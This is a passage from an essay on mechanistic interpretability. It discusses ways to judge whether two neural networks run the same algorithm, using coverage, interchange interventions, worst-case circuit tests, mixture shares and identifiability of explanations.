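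The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a location with no influence on the answer would match the X model's predictions on about 75% of swaps, barely below the 0.8 threshold. In this task, replacing X changes the correct answer only when the new X differs from the old one (half the time) and the answer depends on X (also half the time). In the addition task, a location with no influence would match the X + Y model on only about 7% of swaps, so the same threshold is a much harder test.

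A hypothesis can fit some inputs perfectly and still be false. One hypothesis is that the network stores X, and another is that it stores X after applying any "not" attached to it. The two make identical predictions for every swap between inputs that both have the "not" or both lack it. If the network stores only the second quantity, the first hypothesis could therefore still cover 32 inputs, half of the set, with no failed swaps. Adding a second model may then correct an error in the first rather than reveal a second method.

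The addition results are also hard to interpret because the simple models describe stages of a calculation as well as ways of doing it. If layer 7 still holds X separately on some inputs and already holds X + Y on others, the network may be running one algorithm that finishes sooner on some inputs. Two networks with the same method could then have different coverage at layer 7 because one of them adds earlier. Coverage at a single layer therefore can't distinguish a difference in method from a difference in timing, though comparing coverage across all layers would help.

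### Coverage as a test of sameness

Suppose that algorithm A covers a fraction c₁ of inputs in one network and c₂ in another. The inputs on which A describes both networks make up at least

c₁ + c₂ − 1

of the total, and no more than the smaller of the two. Two networks with 80% coverage may share only 60% of inputs. If both have 50%, they may share none: one could use A when the repeated name comes first in an IOI sentence and B when it comes second, and the other the reverse. They would have the same coverage of A and never use the same method on the same prompt. With more networks the guarantee weakens quickly. Ten networks that A covers at 90% each need not have a single input in common.

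One fix is to compare the covered inputs and report the fraction on which both networks get the same label. In the case above, this correctly gives 0% instead of a match. The comparison needs a list of labelled inputs for each network, which is feasible for 64 logical expressions or 1,000 sums. For ordinary text, researchers would need a rule that predicts the label of a new input, but the greedy search produces only a list. It is unclear whether such rules exist even for IOI, where some evidence points to prompt-specific circuits.

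Labelling inputs does not help when a network uses two algorithms on every input. Imagine one network that runs only A, one that runs only B and one that runs both in parallel, where either algorithm alone is enough for the right answer. Suppose an algorithm covers an input if its components reproduce the answer when researchers ablate everything else. In the parallel network, A covers 100% of inputs, and so does B. The parallel network then counts as the same as both the A-only and B-only networks, although those two differ from each other. Sameness by coverage is therefore not transitive, as was also true under the rule that allowed a 20-point difference in shares. A stricter cut-off would not help here because every figure is 100%.

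*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network containing two circuits that each have full coverage but calculate the answer differently. The network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. It has six components and combines their outputs with exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One component passes on x₂, another passes on x₁, and a third computes x₁ ⊕ x₂. The first component alone gives the right output on all four possible inputs. So do the other two together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

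Interchange interventions avoid the double match, but only by favouring the algorithm with the stronger effect on the output. If we swap A's internal value in the parallel network, A's components raise the logit of the new answer while B's still raise the logit of the old one. If A adds 4 and B adds 2, the network gives the new answer on every input and A's IIA is 100%. Swapping B's value doesn't change the output, so B fails wherever the two answers differ. Coverage then gives the same result as the main-route rule, and a small change in the two strengths reverses it.

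We could instead give each network the full set of algorithms that cover it, and count two networks as the same only if their sets match. The parallel network would have the set {A, B}, which differs from both {A} and {B}, and sameness would be transitive again. But Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. The sets are therefore meaningful only relative to a short list of candidates, and adding one candidate could make networks differ that had counted as the same. I still think this is the best version of the coverage criterion, provided that both networks are tested against the same list.

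### How much freedom the search may have

Every test in this section depends on finding where the network stores a quantity. Geiger and colleagues (2021) swapped whole vectors at chosen positions. Pîslar and colleagues trained a linear map to find the directions that store the quantity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

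Their proof needs five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if each input produces a unique activation pattern in a layer, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would have stored, and convert the result of a swap into a state that produces the predicted output. The map computes the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to preserve the information. Coverage would then fail to distinguish between algorithms that solve the task, because each would cover 100% of inputs in every network that meets the conditions.

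The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the experiments found usable ones. Sutter and colleagues tested IOI sentences on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. At random initialisation, a non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA on models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. On the largest model, a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect results throughout training, although the model only began to do the task around step 3,000.

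One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store information as directions in their internal space. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should in a sound test. But Sutter and colleagues note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also learn part of the task. They lean towards the linear assumption here but admit that they cannot justify it formally.

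Testing the map on new inputs is a better reply. When the researchers trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy on the test names was low. A map that has found where the network records name order should also work for names it wasn't trained on. It would also help to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report how much higher the trained network scores. I think these checks answer the objection to coverage, but a coverage figure is meaningful only alongside the type of map used, and two networks' figures are comparable only if both searches allowed equally flexible maps.

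A weak search can also make coverage look lower than it is. Rai and colleagues tested EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG improves on, by scoring circuits on the same kind of prompt that produced them. Of 59 scores, 17 fell below 0.3, and four were no better than the score of a fully ablated model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports a clearer case from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built for testing these methods. On one task, EAP's circuits averaged 26% on new prompts, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size averaged 100%. Someone who ran only EAP might have concluded that the network ran a second algorithm.

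### The worst inputs

If an algorithm explains 95% of inputs, it may be slightly off on the other 5%, or the network may be doing something else entirely there. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the inputs on which three published circuits do worst: the IOI circuit; the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year; and the "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

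For each task they paired 1,000 test inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, then ran the circuit on each test input with every connection outside the circuit set to its value on the replacement input. They used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's predicted probabilities were from the full model's. It is 0 when the two are identical. As a rough guide, if the full model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.6 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

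| Circuit | Average, any replacement | Worst, any replacement | Average, matched replacement | Worst, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

"Matched" replacements follow the original studies. For IOI, they change only the names and keep the same place and object. With these replacements, the IOI circuit is close to the model on average, but its worst case is over 15 standard deviations from that average. Given a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave away a necklace, GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The greater-than circuit does much better. Its top prediction matches the model's even in its ten worst cases with unrestricted replacements.

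uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI sentences often involved romantic objects, and suggested that components outside the circuit might lie dormant in ordinary sentences and become active in these. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the unrestricted test, six of the ten worst cases featured a kiss or a necklace, but the other four featured a basketball. Half of the ten also used the same replacement sentence, and so did seven of the ten worst docstring cases. Some of the failures therefore come from the values inserted outside the circuit rather than from the test input. The researchers defend the unrestricted test on the ground that Wang and colleagues' algorithm makes no use of the place or the object, so changing them should not matter.

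Worst-case testing can be read as a stricter form of coverage. With matched replacements, the circuit covers 95% of the IOI pairs if the allowed divergence is 1.65, and 99% if it is 2.49. Covering 100% requires allowing the worst-case divergence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many inputs a percentile claim requires. They estimate an upper limit for the 95th percentile by taking a slightly higher percentile, such as the 96th, of a set of independent samples. The chance that this limit is high enough follows from the binomial distribution, and 1,282 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Sampling cannot bound the worst case in this way, because the sample may miss a rare failure.

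Worst-case agreement is too strict a criterion of sameness, since one odd sentence could make two otherwise identical networks count as different. It is more useful for checking what an average hides. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) follows up this line of work by testing whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. A hand-built circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Circuits chosen specifically to match the model's output probabilities also showed a gap between faithfulness and shared errors. Errors are important evidence because any two algorithms that solve a task agree wherever both are right. Geiger and colleagues' cliques contain only examples the network labelled correctly, so they leave out the inputs most likely to distinguish two algorithms.

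uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had proposed building worst-case tests into the search for circuits. Hadad and colleagues do this for small image-recognition networks. Their search removes a component only if a verification program can prove that the remaining circuit stays within a set distance of the full network for *every* input in a small neighbourhood around the test images. It does this by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and proving a limit on the difference between their outputs. Circuits from the same search, but with ordinary sampling in place of proof, passed this test in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits passed in all cases and were only slightly larger. For one set of photographs, the search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second.

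The guarantee covers only images very close to the ones tested. Current verification programs also cannot handle the largest models, so the worst known input for a language model may not be the worst one that exists.

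## Comparing whole mixtures, weights and routing included

The criteria so far reduce a network to a name or a percentage. A third approach compares whole mixtures. It describes a network by its algorithms, each algorithm's share of the work, and the routing, which is the rule that determines how those shares depend on the input. It counts two networks as the same when all three match.

For a given list of algorithms, let w_A(x) be the share of algorithm A on input x. On every input the shares are at least 0 and add up to 1. The average share of A is the mean of w_A(x) over all inputs, and routing is how the share on each input differs from that mean. In the introduction's example, one network had shares of (0.6, 0.4) on every prompt, while the other had (1, 0) on 60 prompts and (0, 1) on 40. A averages 60% in both networks, but their routing differs, so on this view they are different.

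### What averaging hid in children's addition

Psychologists faced the same problem with children learning to add. For about 15 years they accepted the "min model", on which first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". The number of counts equals the smaller number, so solution times should rise linearly with it. They did, for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

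Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, summarises a study he had published a year earlier as "The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies". He timed young children on simple sums, as earlier researchers had, but also asked them how they had solved them. Averaged over all trials, the times rose with the smaller number, as before, and on their own would have led to the usual conclusion that children count up from the larger number. But the children reported doing this on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most used at least three. The common alternatives were counting from one and remembering the answer.

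In a later experiment, some children said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number, so Siegler checked the reports against solution times. On trials where children reported counting up, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in earlier studies. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. The same check works for any claimed mixture, because each method's model should fit the data sorted to that method better than it fits all the data together.

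A made-up child shows how the averages could mislead. She counts up on 36% of trials, which takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and otherwise remembers the answer in 3 seconds. If m is the smaller number, her average time is

0.36 × (2 + m) + 0.64 × 3 = 2.64 + 0.36m.

This is exactly linear in m, although she counts up on just over a third of trials. The only clue is that the slope is 0.36 seconds per count instead of 1, and an experimenter would need to know how fast she counts to notice it.

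Siegler also studied routing, or how children choose a strategy for each problem. Kindergarteners and first graders counted up more often on 9 + 1 and counted from one more often on 5 + 5. Counting up takes one count instead of ten on 9 + 1, but five instead of ten on 5 + 5, and young children find each count harder when they start from an arbitrary number. In his computer simulation, the probability of using a strategy is its strength divided by the total strength of all the strategies. Strength combines the strategy's past speed and accuracy on that problem with its record on all problems. If counting up has strength 6 and its two rivals have 3 and 1, the simulation counts up 60% of the time. This rule describes the mixture completely, since it also predicts how often a child will use each strategy on a sum they have never seen.

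### Measuring a share

Researchers who study networks have to work out the shares from the components. There are at least three ways to do it.

The first is a component's direct contribution, how much its own output adds to the score of the right answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) distinguishes this from the total effect, which includes whatever later components do with the output. An attention head that fetches a number for an MLP block to add may have a large total effect but almost no direct one. Ranking components by direct contribution therefore favours those at the end of a route.

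The second is the loss under ablation, which is how much performance falls when researchers remove the component.

The third is the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. To compute it, we remove every component, then restore them one at a time and record how much performance each one adds. A component's Shapley value is the average of that gain over every possible order of restoring the components. The values always add up to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance with everything removed.

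In the introduction's toy pair, P and Q can each supply the answer without the other. Performance is 0 with neither and 1 with either or both. If we restore P first, P gains 1 and Q then adds nothing. If we restore Q first, Q gains 1 and P adds nothing. Each component's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = ½. The three measures disagree:

| Pair | Direct contribution: P, Q | Loss under single ablation: P, Q | Shapley value: P, Q |
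|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (both always act) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Backup (Q acts only without P) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley value corrects the zeros from single ablation, but it can't distinguish the two versions because it depends only on performance after removals. Only the direct contribution shows that Q is idle in the backup version.

Shapley values can also be the same for two components that each do the task alone and two that must work together. If the network needs both P and Q, restoring the second one adds 1, whichever it is, so each again has a Shapley value of ½. Ablating either one alone causes a loss of 1, so the two losses total 200%. A "50/50 mixture" by Shapley value could therefore be two complete methods or two halves of one method.

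Adding backups also changes Shapley values. If one component produces the output and nine dormant ones could each replace it, all ten have a Shapley value of one tenth, although the intact network runs exactly as it would without the nine. The values also depend on how components are grouped. Suppose algorithm A has two components that are each sufficient on their own, and algorithm B has one. Scored separately, the components get a third each, so A's share is two thirds. If we remove and restore whole algorithms instead, A and B get half each.

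Exact values also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. For a circuit as large as the IOI one, researchers would have to sample the orders.

The direct contribution better measures what produces the answer in the intact network, as long as the credit goes to whole routes and not only to their last components. The Shapley value is better for finding what the network could lose and still work. A comparison of two networks should use the same measure for both, because using different measures could make even identical networks look different.

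### Three networks with the same average

Let A and B be two methods for the same task, and divide the inputs into two halves. Network 1 uses only A on the first half and only B on the second. Network 2 does the opposite. Network 3 blends the methods equally on every input. Averaged over all inputs, each network uses 50% A and 50% B.

A standard way to measure the distance between two sets of shares is to add up the absolute differences and halve the total:

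d = ½ × (|difference in A's share| + |difference in B's share|).

The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 when the networks have no algorithm in common. We can compute it from the average shares, or compute it for each input and average the results.

| Networks | Distance between average shares | Average per-input distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

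All three networks have the same averages. But networks 1 and 2 never use the same method on the same input, so the per-input distance between them is as large as it can be. The per-input distance is never smaller than the distance between averages, because averaging can only preserve or reduce differences.

An option between the two is to compare how the shares are spread across inputs, ignoring which inputs get which shares. Networks 1 and 2 then match, because each uses A alone on half of its inputs and B alone on the other half, while network 3 differs from both. This comparison is enough to predict, for example, that removing A will break half of the answers in both networks if nothing compensates for its loss. Predicting which answers will break requires the shares for each input.

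Per-input distances depend on the choice of test prompts, as coverage and main routes do. If two networks differ completely on one kind of prompt and agree on the rest, the distance between them is 0.1 when that kind makes up a tenth of the test and 0.5 when it makes up half. Measurement noise also inflates these distances. If a method reports A's share on each prompt as 0.4 or 0.6 at random, two measurements of the same network will differ by 0.2 on about half of the prompts, so the network will seem to be 0.1 away from itself. The average shares would barely differ, because the errors cancel.

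### In-context learning as a mixture

Researchers have measured mixtures most thoroughly in small transformers that learn in context, meaning they work out a task from examples in the input without further training.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to predict each next symbol in sequences that used ten different symbols. The sequences were generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence had 512 symbols and came from one of a fixed set of chains, but the network wasn't told which one. The number of chains in the set ranged from 4 to 2,048 across experiments.

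Park and colleagues describe four algorithms for this task, each combining one of two kinds of count with one of two ways of using it. An algorithm can count how often each symbol occurs, or how often each symbol follows another. After A B A B A C A, the first count makes A the most likely next symbol because it is the most common, while the second makes B the most likely because it has followed A two times out of three. "Inference" algorithms predict directly from the counts. "Retrieval" algorithms use the counts to judge which of the training chains the sequence resembles, then average those chains' predictions, giving more weight to closer matches.

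They then fitted a mixture of the four algorithms to each network's predictions. The mixture was a weighted average of the algorithms' probabilities, with non-negative weights that summed to 1, chosen to minimise the squared error against the network's probabilities. The fits were almost perfect in every setting.

The shares changed during training. With 64 chains, the network moved from inference based on symbol counts to inference based on transitions. After about 1,000 steps, it began to drift towards retrieval based on transitions, which does better on the training chains but worse on new ones, because it can only combine chains it has already seen. The fitted weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and then fall. This is better evidence than the close fit, because Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains.

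Shares also depended on the network's size. With an embedding (the list of numbers for each token) four times wider, transition-based inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have very different mixtures if their widths differ.

These weights are shares of the network's *predictions*, a fourth measure alongside the three above. Each checkpoint has one set of weights for all sequences, so they are averages and don't measure routing. That raises Siegler's worry that an average conceals several kinds of trial. A close fit partly answers it. If A gives the right symbol a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5, a network that switches between them outputs 0.9 or 0.5, while an equal blend always outputs 0.7 and is wrong by 0.2 every time. An almost perfect fit therefore leaves little room for switching on sequences where the algorithms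 disagree. But Park and colleagues also found that the dominant algorithm can change with the length of the context, a simple form of routing that calls for separate weights at different lengths.

A mixture of algorithms could match a network's predictions even if the network had no separate mechanism for each one. Park and colleagues found preliminary evidence of separate mechanisms. They could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons once transition-based retrieval had taken over, but not while transition-based inference dominated.

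Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict the shares from the training conditions. They compare networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is in the training set. The generalising predictor assumes only that the task comes from the same broad distribution as the training tasks.

One of the three tasks is to guess the colour of the next ball from an urn. In a simplified version with two colours, the network was trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and has seen red, red, blue. The memorising predictor calculates how likely each urn was to produce that sequence (0.081 and 0.009), so it treats the first urn as nine times as likely. Its probability of red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The generalising predictor starts by treating all proportions of red as equally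 likely and arrives at (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. A network that answers 71% is halfway between them. Any other method that gave 71% would fit this one case just as well, so the weights are meaningful only across many sequences.

In their model, the share of the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, estimated from the compressed size of a file containing the predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in accuracy can outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts towards memorising.

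Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (α, γ and an exponent in the complexity penalty) across the checkpoints of 11 training runs. Their model reproduced the networks' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit) in a linear regression task, 92% agreement in a classification task and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. They repeated the analysis with other network widths, context lengths and task sizes, for 72 sets of results in all. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

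The shares in the formula are very sensitive to η near the crossover. The memorising share is 12% when η is −2, 50% when η is 0 and 88% when η is 2. Slight differences in training could therefore give two networks quite different mixtures near the crossover, but nearly identical ones far from it. The formula has no term for the individual input, so it predicts shares without routing. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on sequences like those in training, and they chose tasks for which two predictors are nearly enough.

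Two predictors may not always be enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a network could solve either from the context or from information stored in its weights. After long training, the network settled on an unexpected combination of the two, which the paper treats as a strategy in its own right. A researcher who fitted only the two pure strategies might report shares for both and miss the method the network ended up with. The paper also finds that strategies can help each other develop while competing, so one strategy's share may partly depend on another's.

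### Addition in large language models

Two studies disagree about how large language models add. Both examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, though the Llama models came from different releases.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The models studied read numbers up to several hundred as single tokens, so they can't just add the digits in columns. In the layers of Llama3-8B that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. On 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others fire on patterns such as the first number being even. The combined effect of these neurons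 identifies 158, though no single rule does.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic they had defined by inspection. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fit its pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The drop was not larger partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer and partly because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their pattern. Disabling the neurons matched to a prompt's own heuristics reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. The routing is unusually explicit here because each neuron's pattern shows which inputs it works on.

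Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the same kinds of model use the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. According to them, a model stores each number as a position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line that tracks the number's size. Together these form a helix. To add 36 and 59, the model rotates the positions. On the circle of ten it moves 9 places from 6 to 5, and on the circle of a hundred it moves from 36 to 95. Later MLP blocks read the answer from the combined position.

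To test this, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the model's internal state for that number with the helix's version of the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real state, 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. When the task was dividing by 5 and rounding down, the helix raised the logit by 4.55, less than the general-purpose summary's 5.24, so they say the models may also represent numbers in other ways for other tasks.

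The accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, who also model individual neurons with helices, would describe it as reading the period-10 circular feature of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on adding numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that one. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part in addition but consider them only a piece of the mechanism.

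Under the mixture criterion, GPT-J is a mixture of many rules whose shares change from sum to sum if heuristics are on the list, but close to a single algorithm with a share of 100% if the Clock is. Someone who compared Nikankin and colleagues' description of GPT-J with Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of Pythia would conclude that the models add differently, even though each study found its own mechanism in both.

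Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel pathways when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so its verbal reports are a worse guide to its method than those of Siegler's children were to theirs. The evidence for the pathways is indirect because it comes from the study's simplified replacement model, in which, according to *Circuit Tracing*, more readable components replace the MLP blocks they are trained to imitate. MLP blocks did most of the arithmetic in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

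A reasonable rule is to list only methods that could complete the task alone on at least some inputs. Counting up and remembering the answer both qualify, as do Park and colleagues' four algorithms. Claude's two pathways do not, because neither can produce the answer alone, so calling Claude "50% magnitude, 50% last digit" would treat two steps of one algorithm as two algorithms. Shapley values could lead to this mistake, since they split credit equally between parts that only work together. Most of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics would not qualify either, which makes the whole bag a single algorithm in which every rule adds to some answers' scores and the answer with the highest total is chosen. A person probably could not follow a procedure with thousands of rules, so a bag like this strains the idea of an algorithm as something people can read.

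### Whether two networks would ever match

One objection is that no two networks would count as the same. Shares are continuous, so two networks would have exactly equal shares on every input only by coincidence. Even one network would usually have different shares at two points in its training. A criterion under which every pair of networks is different can't help us decide whether findings about one network apply to another.

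The usual reply is that sameness can be a matter of degree, so researchers would report a distance, such as 0.04 or 0.6, instead of a verdict. In the in-context learning studies, a network's predictions are a weighted average of its algorithms' predictions. If two such networks have the same algorithms and their weights on those algorithms for an input are a distance d apart, the probabilities they give any answer to that input differ by at most d. For example, moving 5% of the weight from one algorithm to another changes the probability of any answer by at most 5 percentage points, and by that much only if one algorithm is certain of the answer and the other rules it out.

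The guarantee does not hold in reverse. Networks 1 and 2 above are at the maximum distance, but they give identical answers wherever A and B agree. The distance can therefore show a difference that testing the networks' answers would miss, and that might matter on new inputs where A and B disagree.

Measuring sameness by degree also avoids the main-route rule's abrupt change of verdict at one half. Shares of 55% and 45% differ by 0.1, just as shares of 65% and 55% do. A yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off, and sameness is then no longer transitive. A cut-off of 0.5, for example, would count network 3 as the same as both 1 and 2, although 1 and 2 are at the maximum distance from each other. A sensible way to set the cut-off would be to train several copies of one network from different random starting points and measure the distances between them. Two networks no further apart than those copies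 are the same for most purposes. Near the crossover in Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the copies might be far apart, so the cut-off would be loose there.

The dependence on the list of algorithms is harder to deal with. If one network's predictions are 60% count-based inference and 40% transition-based retrieval, and another's are 60% transition-based inference and 40% transition-based retrieval, the distance between them is 0.6 on Park and colleagues' list of four. It falls to 0 if we merge the two kinds of inference, as a list containing only "memorising" and "generalising" would. Merging entries can never increase the distance, and a list with one entry ("some method that does the task") makes every pair of networks identical, so anyone could make two networks match by choosing a coarse enough list.

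A list can also be too fine. If two entries make almost the same predictions on the test inputs, the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them, and the fitted shares may be arbitrary. Wurgaft and colleagues' two predictors come close to this when there are very many training tasks, because memorising them all then gives nearly the same answers as generalising.

Evidence can narrow the choice of a list of algorithms, but it can't select a single one. A list that is too short should leave errors that the fitted mixture cannot explain. A list with a false entry may fit the test inputs but fail on new ones, so Park and colleagues' prediction of performance on unseen chains is stronger evidence than their close fit. Interchange interventions can test whether the network computes the intermediate quantities that an algorithm requires. Several lists may still pass these tests, as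 the studies of addition suggest, and some of them will group the same neurons differently. A distance between mixtures therefore depends on the list, and two laboratories can compare their distances only if they used the same one.

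## Comparing networks without naming either one's algorithm

A fourth approach compares two networks directly, without listing candidate algorithms or naming the one each network runs. The argument for it is that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms, so comparing either names or circuits can mislead.

### Counting explanations in toy networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations a single network can have. In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with the data. By analogy, they call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers apply. They used networks small enough that they could try a very large number of explanations.

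Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR) and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it with the two methods researchers usually use.

The circuit-first search tested every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that matched the neuron's activations. On average, a circuit had 536 valid sets of labels, or about 45,500 explanations in total across the 85 circuits.

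One neuron can get two labels. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but hundreds remained in the XOR network.

The algorithm-first search started with two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons in this network that held the formulas' intermediate values, using interchange interventions as the test. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either holds. The search found 159 placements of these values with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

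As Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Much of this multiplicity doesn't matter for comparing algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same formula in different neurons. Their list of sub-networks can also include both a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary connection. More seriously, two different formulas passed the same strict test in the same network.

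That result has two possible explanations, and the counts can't distinguish between them. The test may be too weak to pick out the formula that the network uses. Or the network, which has more neurons than XOR requires, may hold the intermediate values of both formulas. In that case it has parallel mechanisms, and both formulas describe it correctly.

The problem may also be smaller in networks trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no significant change after that. Language models learn a great many tasks with the same components, so fewer rival explanations may fit them. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically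 from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why. Sutter and colleagues' work on IOI in Pythia models is a reason to doubt that it disappears, since a flexible enough search fitted an algorithm even to models that could not do the task.

### The pluralist reply

Some philosophers of science would accept several explanations of one network. They are explanatory pluralists, who think the world is too complex for a single complete explanation and that different explanations can serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different basic quantities and make identical predictions. On the pluralist view, the question of whether two networks run the same algorithm is incomplete until we specify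 a purpose and a level of description.

The best case for this view comes from examples in which two people need different answers and both are right. Suppose two networks both solve the IOI task by discarding the repeated name, but one passes along which name to avoid and the other passes along which position to avoid. Someone who wants to know whether a sentence with both names repeated will confuse the networks can treat them as the same. Someone who wants to switch off the behaviour by blocking the name signal has to treat them as different, because blocking it would not affect the second network.

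In their paper on comparing networks, Sun and Toneva prove a theorem that supports the pluralists' point about levels. If we may describe networks at any level, any two networks with the same outputs share an algorithm, because the trivial model, which has no intermediate steps, fits both. So unless we fix the level, saying that two networks run the same algorithm means only that they have the same outputs.

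Differences in purpose or level of detail don't explain the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues held both fixed. The two formulas are competing answers to the same question at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore discuss the more pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour, and if two explanations do this equally well, we can use either.

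Méloux and colleagues think that a dispute about interchange interventions disappears once each side says what its explanation is for. Makelov and colleagues argued that these interventions can activate pathways that normally lie dormant, so that the explanation misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues defended the method partly because its explanations still predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues seem right about explanations, but two networks could be equally easy to control through a pathway that is active in one and dormant in the other. Whether they run the same algorithm would still depend on whether we care about what they do when nobody intervenes. Even after we choose a purpose and a level, as pluralists advise, we still need a method of comparing the networks.

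### Equivalence through implementations

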